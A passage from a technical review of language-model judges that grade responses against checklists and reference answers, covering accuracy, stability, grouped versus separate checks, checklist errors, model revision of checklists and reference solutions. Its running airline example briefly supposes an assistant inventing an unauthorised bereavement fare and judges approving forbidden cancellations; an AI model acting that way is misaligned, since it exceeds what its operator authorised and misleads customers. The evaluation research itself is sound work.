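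On the easy system-prompt checks, the open model gpt-oss-120b had a balanced accuracy of 0.908. On the hard ones, it scored 0.794, compared with 0.789 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.700 for GPT-5.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.521) and GPT-4o (0.495) were close to chance. OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the hard checks, at 0.824, but it was one of the two models that had set the labels.

These scores understate how well judges would do on an ordinary checklist, because the team removed the checks that nobody disputed. The labels are also imperfect. People who labelled a sample of 160 checks from both sets agreed with the benchmark's labels 85% of the time. The results still show that a judge can do well on most checks and little better than chance on the contested ones.

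Judges can get a check wrong even when people don't find it difficult. *PROBE* (2026) tested a judge on whether AI agents had violated any of four policies. Human annotators disagreed on only one case. In the 207 cases where they agreed, they found 42 violations, while the judge reported 159. The judge missed 4 of the 42 violations and wrongly failed 121 of the 165 cases without one, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.59. The judges on tau2-bench made the opposite error when they approved forbidden cancellations.

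### Partial compliance and rewording

A yes/no check forces the judge to choose even when a response only partly meets a requirement, for instance by mentioning an airline's refund form without linking to it. MCJudgeBench, which has 653 constraints with human labels, allows a third answer for partial compliance. Because most of the constraints were fully satisfied, Lee and colleagues supplemented overall accuracy with the average of the F1 scores for the three answers. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, scored 0.637 on this measure. Judges did worst on partial compliance, which they labelled as full compliance more often than they labelled it correctly. An airline that cares about the link should ask "Does the response contain a working link to the form?" rather than "Does it deal with refunds?"

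Lee and colleagues also measured how often a judge's answers changed when they should have stayed the same:

- They changed the layout of the judge's prompt, for example by listing the constraints in a different order. Between 2.9% and 10.5% of answers changed, depending on the judge.
- They paraphrased or rearranged the response in ways that people confirmed did not affect the labels. Between 3.6% and 7.5% of answers changed.
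- They ran the same prompt five times at a setting that allows randomness. Between 2.9% and 35.4% of constraints received at least two different answers.

The last figures look worse partly because an answer has more chances to change over five runs than over two. Between any two runs, 1.6% to 18.1% of answers differed, and the two small open models had the highest rates.

Letting the judge reason before answering improved the averaged F1 of every model tested both with and without reasoning, but it did not always make the answers more stable. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of constraints whose answers differed across five runs rose from 2.9% to 14.1% with reasoning. When rewording changed whether an answer was correct, it corrected errors about as often as it introduced them, so a changed answer mostly signals a borderline case.

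A developer can reduce random variation by asking the judge several times and taking the majority answer. On RuVerBench, three to five votes gave most of the possible gain. Voting cannot remove an error that the judge makes every time.

### Answering checks together or one at a time

The developer can send the judge the whole checklist in one call or make a separate call for each check. AdvancedIF's published prompt includes all the checks and has the judge answer each one before giving an overall verdict. Autorubric uses separate calls so that one check doesn't influence the judge's answer to another. For example, a judge that has rated the refund response's tone as sympathetic might then grade its promise of money more leniently.

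Pan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when they answered one check at a time. Peng and colleagues tested six judges and found that the effect depended on what the judge had to read. Grouping checks had small, mixed effects on research reports, but on coding sessions every judge did worse with four or five checks per call, often by more than 10 points. In those sessions, the judge had to search a very long record for several unrelated pieces of evidence at once. Short chat replies are more like the research reports, so an airline could probably group its checks for short replies and use a separate call for each check on long conversations with many tool calls.

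Using several judges helps less than it seems to, because they often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges on 5,003 human-labelled items from seven benchmarks. When one judge was wrong, another gave the same wrong answer more often than it would have if their errors were independent. This held whether the judges read one criterion at a time or the whole rubric.

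In Peng and colleagues' study, the errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 16% on research reports. But independent judges with similar error rates would overlap by only about 4%, if overlap means the number of errors two judges share divided by the number made by either. The result is therefore compatible with the previous one, though it seems to show the opposite. Agreement between judges is still useful evidence. When all four judges in Pan and colleagues' study agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time on a set of checks that people had labelled.

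### Whether splitting the answer helps

A prompt that makes the judge work through an answer in parts usually also tells it more about what to look for. If the judge does better with this prompt than with a brief one, the extra detail may be the cause, not the splitting. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) therefore compares prompts with similar amounts of detail.

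Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to say whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. A correct but incomplete answer counted as partly supported. Zhang tested four prompts:

- Split the candidate into claims and look for each one in the reference.
- Grade the candidate as a whole, using a short rubric that covers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail.
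- Split the reference into claims and look for each one in the candidate.
- Split both.

The questions came from three datasets, with 400 candidate answers for each. ASQA has ambiguous questions, and a full answer covers several readings. QAMPARI has questions with long lists of answers. In both, half the candidates left out about half of the answers in the reference. In TruthfulQA, half the candidates were false, and many of these were common misconceptions. The table shows the range of accuracy across three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite.

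| Prompt | ASQA | QAMPARI | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the candidate | 55.0–77.8% | 92.8–97.5% | 96.3–97.8% |
| Grade as a whole | 69.8–85.0% | 99.3–99.8% | 93.0–97.0% |
| Split the reference | 86.8–97.5% | 99.5–99.8% | 95.5–98.5% |
| Split both | 75.5–90.0% | 98.3–99.3% | 96.8–98.0% |

On ASQA and QAMPARI, every judge was more accurate when grading the whole answer than when splitting it, and grading it whole used fewer tokens. On TruthfulQA, splitting was slightly more accurate, but the difference was clear for only one of these three judges and for a fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6. So when the prompts were similarly detailed, splitting did not generally improve accuracy.

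The prompts were not perfectly matched, because the rubric mentioned completeness and the main prompt for splitting the candidate answer did not. Zhang tested the effect of this difference on 50 ASQA answers with Claude Opus 4.6. A splitting prompt that mentioned completeness still scored 78%, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the rubric.

The likely reason is that a list of the candidate's claims cannot include what the candidate left out. If the airline's assistant gives accurate advice on flights but omits the refund form, a judge that checks each statement in the reply will find nothing wrong. Splitting the reference gives the judge a list of what a complete answer should contain, and on ASQA this method beat grading the answer as a whole by 12.5 to 21.3 points. Most checklists are similar to a split reference, because someone decides what the response should contain before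 reading it. Zhang did not test checklists written by people, but the result suggests that much of a checklist's value depends on which items it includes.

The best prompt also depends on which answers the labels count as good. Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by hand and accepted nine incomplete ASQA answers that the original labels had marked as only partly supported. Measured against Zhang's labels, splitting the candidate was more accurate than grading it as a whole by one or two answers for each judge, and splitting the reference was the least accurate. The differences are tiny and rest on one person's labels, but they show how a list of required content can lead a judge to mark down an answer that a reasonable reader would accept.

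### From accurate checks to a verdict on intent

On clear checks, the best judges usually give the answer a careful person would, but small errors add up over a long checklist. Suppose a response satisfies all n checks and must pass every one. If the judge confirms each satisfied check with probability p, and its errors are independent, the response passes with probability pⁿ. The best judge on SEQUOR confirmed 91.1% of the compliant answers. With ten checks, about the average for AdvancedIF's system-prompt conversations, it would pass only 0.911¹⁰, or 39%, of fully compliant responses. To pass 90% of them, it would need to confirm about 99% of the satisfied checks. Errors probably cluster on certain responses, so the real pass rate would be higher than 39%, but accuracy on single checks can still greatly overstate the accuracy of the final verdicts.

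A judge that answers every check correctly can still reach the wrong verdict, because a reply that invents a special bereavement fare can pass every check on the airline's list. Tests of single checks cannot detect this problem, because their labels record only whether a response satisfies a check. To detect it, the operator would have to label whole responses without seeing the checklist, and the developer would then compare those labels with the checklist's verdicts. None of these studies did this. AdvancedIF comes closest, since the same person wrote each conversation and its checklist, but it derives the checks from explicit instructions and avoids prompts with ambiguous intentions.

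## What a checklist leaves out or wrongly demands

A judge sometimes reaches the wrong verdict because its checklist requires something the operator doesn't care about or omits something the operator does care about. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems by giving the same judge the same responses with different checklists.

### The same reports with different checklists

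The team invented 12 cloud-computing systems and wrote an inventory of each system's configuration. Each inventory contained two planted security problems and some minor details that a report could mention or leave out. In the storage system, for example, anyone on the internet could read a folder of payroll files, and access logging was off. Each system had two correct reports and four flawed ones. A flawed report missed a planted problem, described one that didn't exist, attributed one to the wrong resource or overstated a problem's impact. The team therefore knew the right verdict on all 24 correct and 48 flawed reports.

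The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, read the inventory, the report and a checklist, and passed the report only if every answer was yes. The researchers wrote one checklist by hand, with six checks per system, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote another from the inventories alone, with twelve. The judge rejected every flawed report with either checklist, but it passed 95.8% of the correct reports with the hand-written one and 4.2% with the model-written one.

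Nearly every model-written check that failed a correct report required something the report did not have to contain. For the storage system, one check was whether the report recommended making the payroll folder private. Another was about resource locks, which prevent accidental deletion.

Changing the layout of the checks had little effect:

| Layout | Correct reports passed, hand-written checks | Correct reports passed, model-written checks |
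|---|---|---|
| Yes/no checklist | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| One paragraph, read as a whole | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Each check scored 1 to 5, with 4 needed to pass | 95.8% | 8.3% |

Changing the judge also made little difference. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 passed 95.8% to 100% of the correct reports with the hand-written checklist and 0% to 4.2% with the model-written one. Asgari and colleagues conclude that a judge's strictness comes mostly from the checklist. That holds for narrow checks, but the judges diverged when the standard was vague. When they rated reports for general qualities such as completeness, and a pass required the top score, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports and Opus 79.2%. All three judges are Claude models, and judges from different companies differed far more when they read the same customer-service policy in Li's study.

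The comparison is weaker evidence about whether people write better checks than models, because the researchers had planted the problems and knew what a correct report contained. Opus had to guess, since its instructions required exactly twelve checks per system but did not specify what made a report correct. An airline employee who had to guess what the company wanted could make the same mistake.

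Dropping the checklist is not the answer either. When the judges were asked only whether a report was correct, they all passed every correct report, but Sonnet also passed every report that had missed a planted problem, and Opus passed 75% of them.

The team repeated the test on 160 responses from RAGTruth, half of which human annotators had marked as faithful to their source. Opus wrote ten general checks, listed in order of importance. The balanced accuracies below are calculated from the published rates.

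| What the judge received | Faithful responses passed | Unfaithful responses caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 80.6% | 88.1% | 0.84 |
| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% | 0.85 |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% | 0.76 |
| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% | 0.68 |

Three checks did no harm, but ten rejected more than half of the faithful responses. One question was why Oracle had two chief executives. According to the retrieved passages, its founder had stepped down and two executives would share the job. Annotators had accepted a response that gave the founder's departure as the reason, but it failed a check for conclusions that go beyond the source. That check rejected 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions, depending on the run.

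On a third dataset, of conversation summaries, using ten checks lowered the share of consistent summaries that passed from 91.1% to 76.7% and raised the share of inconsistent ones caught from 76.0% to 83.6%. The drop was smaller there because general consistency checks rarely require anything that a consistent summary lacks.

### How small errors multiply

Suppose check i accepts a share pᵢ of good responses and the checks err independently. Under an all-must-pass rule, the share of good responses that passes is

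p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

If ten checks each independently fail 5% of good responses, only about 60% of good responses (0.95¹⁰) pass all ten. The previous section applied the same formula to a judge that misreads checks, but here a judge that reads every check correctly can still fail good responses because the checks themselves are wrong. Nobody would notice the problem by inspecting one check, since each accepts 95% of good responses.

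The result depends on whether the checks' errors are independent. If all ten checks failed the same 5% of good responses, 95% would pass, and if no two failed the same response, only 50% would. Asgari and colleagues multiplied the checks' pass rates separately for each system and found that the product was within 2 points of the observed pass rate across 12 versions of their checklists.

Adding checks does not necessarily make more correct reports fail. As the hand-written checklist grew from two checks to four and then six, the share of flawed reports caught rose from 52.1% to 74.0% and then 100%, while the share of correct reports passed stayed at 95.8%. The added checks required only things that correct reports already contained.

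Letting a response pass with one "no" can offset bad checks. On a larger set of 108 reports, another model-written checklist passed 5.6% of the correct ones. Three rounds of rewording by a model left that rate unchanged, but allowing one "no" raised it to 69.4%. However, a response with one serious error may also fail only one check. In the storage system, the hand-written checklist caught five flawed reports, but four of them had failed only one check and would pass under the looser rule.

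The airline's sample checklist would pass both the transfer response and the refund response under a rule that allows one "no". The transfer response fails only the check for a link to the refund form, and the refund response fails only the check against promising money. The airline would do better to make the check against promising money compulsory and require the link only when the customer asks for a refund.

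A test set can also make it hard to see that a checklist is too strict. Developers often build test sets by planting errors, so most of the items are flawed. The checklist that passed 5.6% of correct reports caught 98.6% of flawed ones, so its accuracy would be 89% on a set that was nine-tenths flawed but 52% on a balanced one.

### Dividing a failure among the checks

To decide which checks to change, a developer needs to know which ones catch bad responses and which ones fail good ones. Counting the failures on each check is misleading, because several checks may fail the same response. Asgari and colleagues therefore divide the credit for failing a bad response, or the blame for failing a good one, equally among the checks that failed it.

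This equal division is the Shapley value, which this report used earlier to measure how much the source and the requirements each contributed to a judge's accuracy. Let F be the set of checks that the judge answered "no" for one response, and suppose a developer adds the checks to an empty checklist in random order. A check's share is the fraction of possible orders in which adding it changes the verdict. The response passes until the developer adds the first check in F, and fails from then on. A check outside F never changes the verdict, so its share is 0. Each of the |F| checks in F is equally likely to be the first one added, so each has a share of 1/|F|.

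Suppose the airline labels five replies and grades them with its three checks: whether the reply avoids promising money ("Money"), offers a next step ("Next step") and links to the refund form ("Form").

| Reply | Label | Checks answered "no" | Share for each check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund response | Bad | Money | Money 1 |
| Promise of a refund by phone, with no link | Bad | Money, Form | Money ½, Form ½ |
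| Condolences and nothing else | Bad | Next step, Form | Next step ½, Form ½ |
| Transfer response | Good | Form | Form 1 |
| Guidance response | Good | None | None |

Money has 1.5 units of credit, Next step has 0.5, and Form has 1 unit of credit and 1 of blame. The credit totals 3, one unit for each bad reply caught, and the 1 unit of blame is for the good reply that was wrongly failed.

Money is also the only check that fails the refund response, so that response is its unique catch. Without the Form check, the transfer response would pass and all three bad replies would still fail. But Next step would then be the only check that fails the condolences, so the developer has to recalculate the shares after each deletion. A check with no credit may still be necessary, because the labelled replies may not include the error it guards against.

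The calculation reuses the judge's existing answers, so it needs no new model calls. It assumes that the judge would answer a check the same way whatever other checks were on the list. In Asgari and colleagues' tests, 2.1% to 3.5% of answers changed when a check appeared in a longer or shorter list, about the same as on a plain rerun. The assumption is riskier for long agent records, where Peng and colleagues found that grouping checks reduced accuracy.

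In the set of 108 reports, 36 of them correct, the method traced 34 false fails to the model-written checklist and one to the hand-written one.

### A risk nobody had written a check for

The larger set also included 12 reports, one for each system, that tested omissions the checklist's author had not foreseen. The researchers added one more real security problem to each system's inventory, so a report that was correct under the old inventory now omitted a real risk and should fail. In the storage system, the added problem was a set of access keys that nobody had changed for 400 days.

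The hand-written checklist passed all 12. The judge could see the new problem in the inventory, but no check asked about it.

Opus revised its own strict draft checklist after reading 36 reports from four of the systems, each marked pass or fail, and the revised checklist caught all 12. The researchers presented the marks as security analysts' verdicts, but the marks came from how the reports were built. Opus dropped the draft's demand for recommendations and added an open check that the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. The revised checklist passed about 83% of the correct reports, and none of its false fails came from the checks added in this revision.

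The labelled reports included omissions from those four systems, so Opus had already seen four of the added risks. The other eight systems are the better test, and the checklist caught the omissions there too.

Asgari and colleagues then asked a model to review this checklist for ambiguity, gaps and checks that another judge might misread. After four rounds, the revised checklists caught far fewer of the omissions:

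- Opus deleted the open check for nearly every system and, in one note, called it "the vague completeness check". The resulting checklists caught 3 of the 12 omissions (25%) in one run and 1 (8%) in another.
- Sonnet kept the check but replaced the open question with a list of expected items. Its checklist caught 3 of the 12.
- Haiku kept the check but for some systems added that the inventory contained no further weakness, so the judge should normally answer yes. Its checklist caught 8 of the 12.

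For the storage system, Opus objected that the open check hinted at nonexistent problems with keys. The problem added later was of exactly that kind, but Opus was shown only the original inventory, so the check looked vague.

An airline's checklist could fail in the same way, since the invented bereavement fare passes every check on it. The airline could add an open check: "Does the reply help the customer within what the airline has authorised its assistant to offer?" This may be the only check that covers the invented fare, which would pass even a list that forbids promises of refunds, vouchers and upgrades. A reviewer could still reasonably prefer that list, because the open check is vague and people might disagree about some answers. Two of the benchmarks in the previous section exclude subjective or ambiguous checks, so they would probably have excluded this one.

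The security test is easier than the airline's problem. The inventory stated the unforeseen risk, so the judge only had to notice that the report omitted it. The airline's system prompt doesn't mention bereavement, so the judge would have to infer what the airline has authorised. The test supports keeping an open check, but it doesn't show how accurately a judge would answer one about an operator's purpose.

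A very long checklist is another way to avoid omissions. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, had a model generate criteria for four legal review tasks using several search strategies. The full pool covered 87.6% of the criteria on experts' lists, but the top 60 in an automatic ranking covered only 34.9%. Sixty criteria chosen using the experts' lists covered the full 87.6%.

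Criteria ranked higher when they resembled many others in the pool, so an unusual but important one would tend to rank low. The researchers compared only this simple ranking with the informed selection, and they used a model to identify which criteria matched. A better ranking might close much of the gap. But a developer who kept the whole pool would risk a false fail from each unnecessary check.

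### Models that revise toward their own standard

Model review also damaged the hand-written checklist, but by making it too strict. The table shows the results after four rounds for two starting points, the hand-written checklist and the one revised with labels.

| Reviser | Correct reports passed, from the hand-written checklist | Unforeseen omissions caught, from the labelled checklist |
|---|---|---|
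| None (starting point) | 97% | 100% |
| Opus, two runs | 6% and 11% | 25% and 8% |
| Sonnet | 64% | 25% |
| Haiku | 6% | 67% |
| Opus, same number of checks | 72% | 17% |
| Opus, allowed only to delete or merge | 100% | 100% |

Many of the new checks required the report to recommend fixes. Opus's checklists went from one such check to 13 after four rounds of review. The checklists caught 11 of the 12 unforeseen omissions, but only because they failed almost every report.

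Across all the revisions, the models deleted 186 checks. Attribution showed that 78 of these had caught something no other check did, and only 2 carried any blame for failing correct reports. So the models removed many useful checks while leaving or adding ones that failed correct reports.

The public datasets gave similar results. On RAGTruth, revising the checklist based on human labels raised the share of faithful responses that passed from 42.9% to 71.4%, while the share of unfaithful responses caught barely fell. Opus then reviewed the revised checklist and added a check that banned small inaccuracies in minor details, which the annotators had accepted. The share of faithful responses that passed fell to 46.4%.

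More testing by the same model did not help either. In one experiment, the model wrote its own test reports with the verdicts it expected, and a judge graded them. The judge agreed with the model on 71 or 72 of the 72 reports in every round, but the checklist still passed only 5.6% of the genuinely correct reports. The model had written the good test reports to its own standard, so they included the recommendations that the checklist wrongly required. Similarly, with Han and Kim's clarified rubrics, agreement among judges rose without a matching gain in agreement with people.

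Models may revise sound checklists because they tend to find fault when asked to look for it. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave 60 expert-written checklists and 480 deliberately damaged copies to Claude Opus 4.8. The model had to name the fault in each checklist or answer "none", and it answered "none" for only 18% of the undamaged ones. Some of the experts' checklists may have had real flaws, but probably not most of them.

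### When a checklist is worse than none

A poor checklist can lead a judge to a wrong verdict that it would have avoided without one. *RubricBench* includes a user who asks how much 120,000 in savings will grow to after 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written checks required the response to ask for the rate, while the model-written ones required a calculation. Using the model-written checks, the judge rejected a response that asked for the rate and accepted one that assumed 3%. Similarly, if an airline's checklist required every reply to list available flights, a judge could fail a reply that first asked the bereaved traveller where they needed to go.

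Seven judges were 47% to 60% accurate on the benchmark's difficult pairs with checks they wrote themselves, and 73% to 85% accurate with human-written checks. Self-written checks still beat no checklist on those pairs, but model-written criteria can also lower accuracy. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which simple model-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%.

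In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) separated good model-written checklists from bad ones. They trained two small open models, Tulu3-8B and Qwen3-8B, to choose the better of two responses. For each of 300 hard pairs, GPT-5 had rated at least one checklist as good and one as poor.

| Checklist | Tulu3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
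| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

In a separate test, most of the checklists the models wrote for themselves barely changed the judge's confidence, which is consistent with the small effect of a random checklist. Part of the gap between good and poor checklists may come from how GPT-5 rated them. It saw both responses and marked a checklist down for favouring the worse response, so the ratings already partly reflected the result.

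Their remedy, called C2, trains one model to write better checklists and another to reject bad ones. It needs pairs of responses with a recorded preference but no human-written checklists:

1. The base model writes 16 checklists for each pair.
2. For each checklist r, the researchers measure how strongly it leads the model to favour the preferred response: m(r) = log P(preferred response) − log P(other response). Let m₀ be the same quantity without a checklist.
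3. They label a checklist helpful if m(r) is above both 0 and m₀, and misleading if it is below both. They keep the most helpful and the most misleading one for each pair.
4. They train one copy of the model to write checklists like the helpful ones. They train another to choose between responses and to say whether a checklist is helpful or misleading.
5. In use, if the judge calls a checklist misleading, it judges again without it.

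Compared with training the same models without checklists, C2 raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 55.0% to 58.3% for Tulu3-8B and from 74.7% to 78.5% for Qwen3-8B. It also limited the harm from poor checklists. When nine in ten were poor, Qwen3-8B scored 70% with C2 and 52% without it. When nine in ten were good, the weaker Tulu3-8B did slightly worse with C2 (51% against 53%), perhaps because it rejected some useful checklists.

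In their prompt, Kawabata and Sugawara instruct the judge not to trust a checklist that contradicts the user's instructions. This is risky for operators, whose rules may conflict with what a user wants. Because the bereaved traveller wants a refund, the judge might label a check against promising money as misleading and fall back on its own standard. To avoid this, an airline could let the judge reject checks that a model wrote, but not the airline's own rules.

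### Safeguards for revising a checklist

Asgari and colleagues propose treating a change to a checklist like a change to software, which has to pass tests before anyone adopts it. They tried four safeguards on the ten series of revisions that were not limited to deleting or merging:

- The regression test regrades a set of labelled reports and accepts the whole revision only if the results barely worsen.
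- The freeze prevents a model from deleting or rewriting checks that came from people or labels. It also blocks new checks that fail more than half of all reports.
- The attribution rule protects any check with a unique catch and blocks new checks that carry blame.
- The combined safeguard applies both the freeze and the attribution rule.

The regression test rejected every revision in nine of the ten series. In the tenth, it accepted a revision that changed no verdict in the four systems with labelled reports. In the other eight systems, the share of correct reports that passed had fallen from 95.8% to 70.8%.

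The freeze kept the open check, so the checklist still caught every unforeseen omission, but it let in some harmful new checks that failed only a minority of reports. The attribution rule blocked harmful additions better but did not protect the open check. Each system had only one unforeseen omission, and the researchers withheld the label of whichever report they were scoring, so nothing showed that the check was useful. Under this rule, the checklists caught only 25% to 50% of the unforeseen omissions.

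The combined safeguard kept nine of the ten series within 5 points of their starting quality. In the other one, Sonnet rewrote the open check so heavily that the software treated it as new, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 75.0% to 58.3%. The safeguard caught all the unforeseen omissions in every series that started from the labelled checklist. It preserved the initial quality on RAGTruth, but recovered only about half of the loss on the conversation summaries.

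The safeguards mostly worked by rejecting changes, and an airline could get much the same protection by not letting a model revise its checklist. They would be more valuable if they let good revisions through, but there is only one clear example of that. In one RAGTruth series, the attribution rule alone raised the share of faithful responses passed from 71.4% to 85.7%, and the share of unfaithful ones caught also rose slightly.

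Limiting a model to deleting and merging checks was safe on the security reports, but on the conversation summaries it lowered the pass rate for consistent summaries from 78.4% to 70.6%. The merged checks were longer and harder to satisfy.

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) improves checklists by testing them on a variety of responses. It calls a criterion unfair if it fails responses that meet the task's intent, and a checklist incomplete if responses differ in an important way that no criterion covers. In the paper's example, a user wants a column of totals in a spreadsheet. One response uses formulas and another pastes in fixed numbers, which won't update. A checklist that only tests whether the totals are right passes both, but comparing the two responses shows that a criterion is missing.

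On real spreadsheet tasks, their checklists passed 29.5% of wrong outputs, while a simple model-written checklist passed 42.6%. Their checklists failed none of the outputs that the benchmark accepted, while the simple one failed 2.6%. But the model that wrote their checklists had used the correct solutions, and the checklists did about as well before any repairs. Of 19 repairs based on responses from three different models, reviewing agents judged 11 to be improvements and 4 to be regressions, including one that accepted a mistake all three models had made.

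In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) compare how often a strong model and a weak one satisfy each check, and drop checks that the weak model satisfies clearly more often than the strong one. They also add checks for faults that a reviewing model finds in deliberately poor responses. Over two rounds, the average correlation between scores from their checklists and scores from experts' checklists rose from 0.364 to 0.428. *Rubricon* shows that revising a checklist without new labels can help when the revision draws on actual responses, although on two of the four benchmarks the model also had experts' reasoning or example responses. *GenRubric* (2026) also reports closer agreement with experts' checklists after a model trained on its own unlabelled checklists.

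If strong models tend to include recommendations, comparing them with weak models would not have removed the unnecessary demand for recommendations in the security test. Tkachenko and colleagues still advise having experts review the final checklist. For the airline, a developer could collect several assistants' replies to the bereaved traveller and look for differences that no check covers. One assistant might invent a fare and another might transfer the customer, but someone at the airline would still have to decide which reply is acceptable.

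## Reference answers for questions with one right answer

A question about the checked-bag fee is easier to grade than the bereaved traveller's question because it has one right answer, which the airline can give to the judge.

Developers first gave judges reference answers for mathematics problems. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4, when judging, sometimes accepted wrong solutions, even to problems it could solve when asked directly. They had GPT-4 solve each problem separately, then put its solution in the judge's prompt as a reference, which reduced the errors.

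Such a reference can be wrong. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked 40 of these GPT-4 solutions and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One problem asked for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), which is 3. The reference solution dropped a minus sign and concluded that the area was zero, so no triangle existed.

### Questions the judge cannot answer itself

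Krumdick and colleagues studied how well a judge grades answers to questions that it would get wrong itself. They corrected the 40 solutions and worked with financial analysts to write 160 new questions on business and finance, each with a checked solution. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people, mostly analysts, marked each of the 1,200 responses right or wrong. The team kept the 1,036 responses on which the graders reached a clear verdict.

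Five of the models then graded the responses one at a time under three conditions: with no reference, with the judge's own answer as the reference, and with the checked solution as the reference. The table gives each judge's agreement with the human graders (Cohen's kappa).

| Judge | All questions: no reference | All: own answer | All: checked solution | Questions the judge got wrong: no reference | Got wrong: own answer | Got wrong: checked solution |
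|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

Without a reference answer, most of the judges agreed with people mainly on questions the judges could answer themselves. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 on questions it answered correctly and 0.16 on those it got wrong. Yi 1.5 34B was an exception, with low agreement on both (0.23 and 0.18).

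When the judge had the checked solution, its kappa on the questions it had got wrong rose to between 0.56 and 0.81. The judge graded the same responses each time, so a different mix of right and wrong answers can't explain the gain. With the solution, the judge only has to compare two answers instead of first working out the right one. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) also reports that models given the reference could accurately grade other answers to questions they had answered wrongly.

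A weak judge with good references can therefore do better than a strong judge without them. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, scored 0.63 with the checked solutions, while GPT-4o scored 0.52 with its own answers. The result reversed when the judges compared two responses and picked the more correct one, with GPT-4o scoring 0.64 with its own answers and Qwen scoring 0.56 with the checked solutions.

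The study probably overstates the value of the reference solutions somewhat, because the human graders had them too. The graders had to treat the solution as correct and fail any response whose intermediate steps disagreed with it. The judge was also told in its prompt that the reference was always correct. Some of the agreement between the judge and the graders may therefore come from reading the same text. Both could have failed a response that reached the right answer by an unusual route.

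Whether a reference is correct seems to matter more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' kappa was 0.69 when they were shown the human references and 0.61 when they were shown GPT-4o's verified answers, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer could therefore have a model draft the references and pay an expert only to check them.

All five judges date from 2024. Current models can answer many more questions of this kind, but they still can't work out what this airline charges for a bag.

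### Generous and strict judges

A judge that doesn't know the right answer may pass wrong answers or fail right ones. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) tested what judges knew about the task, then had them grade answers in three languages with and without a reference. Without one, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding the reference changed up to 85% of a judge's verdicts in some settings, though this maximum doesn't show how many would change in a typical case. On a sample that people had labelled, the changes generally agreed with the human verdicts. The researchers recommend that developers grade a sample with references before relying on a judge without them.

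Scores on a scale show a similar tendency. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, 12 judges rated responses to 5,000 prompts without a reference, and their ratings clustered near the top of the scale. The paper's explanation is that most responses look good when a judge reads them on their own.

But judges without a reference aren't always generous. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 500 pairs of answers to questions with one right answer. The pairs came from HaluEval, a dataset that matches correct answers with invented ones and supplies a passage for checking them. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

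| What the judge saw | Balanced accuracy | Correct answers failed | Invented answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | about 0.79 | 20% | about 78% |
| Question and answer | 0.645 | 54% | about 83% |
| Question, answer and source passage | 0.852 | 15% | 85% |
| Question, answer and reference | 0.919 | 4% | 88% |

Given only the question and the answer, the judge marked more than half of the correct answers wrong. This judge may have been strict where others were lenient because its prompt listed the kinds of error to look for.

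The reference helped more than the source passage, and two repeats gave almost the same score (0.922 and 0.920). Part of the advantage arises because correct answers in this dataset repeat the reference, so a judge that has the reference will rarely fail them. The invented answers are a fairer test, and the reference raised the share of those that the judge caught only from 85% to 88%. Giving the judge both the reference and the passage scored 0.051 higher than giving it the passage alone, but slightly lower than giving it the reference alone.

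### The judge's own answer as a reference

The HaluEval judge also did better when it was not shown the question. Kumar and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that the question leads the judge to generate its own answer and use it as a reference, so it fails a correct response when its own answer is wrong.

This explanation fits the fall in false fails from 54% to 20%, but the experiment can't confirm it because the two prompts also differed in wording. It is odd that a judge could score about 0.79 without seeing the questions. The invented answers may have contained statements that were false whatever the question was, or the judge may have recognized them by their style. Hiding the user's question is therefore not a sensible general policy. For example, a judge can't grade "$35" without knowing whether the customer asked about a bag or a seat.

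*Do Before You Judge* (2025) uses the same process deliberately. The judge first answers the question itself, then grades the response using its own answer as the reference. That answer may still be wrong, but a developer can see it and check it.

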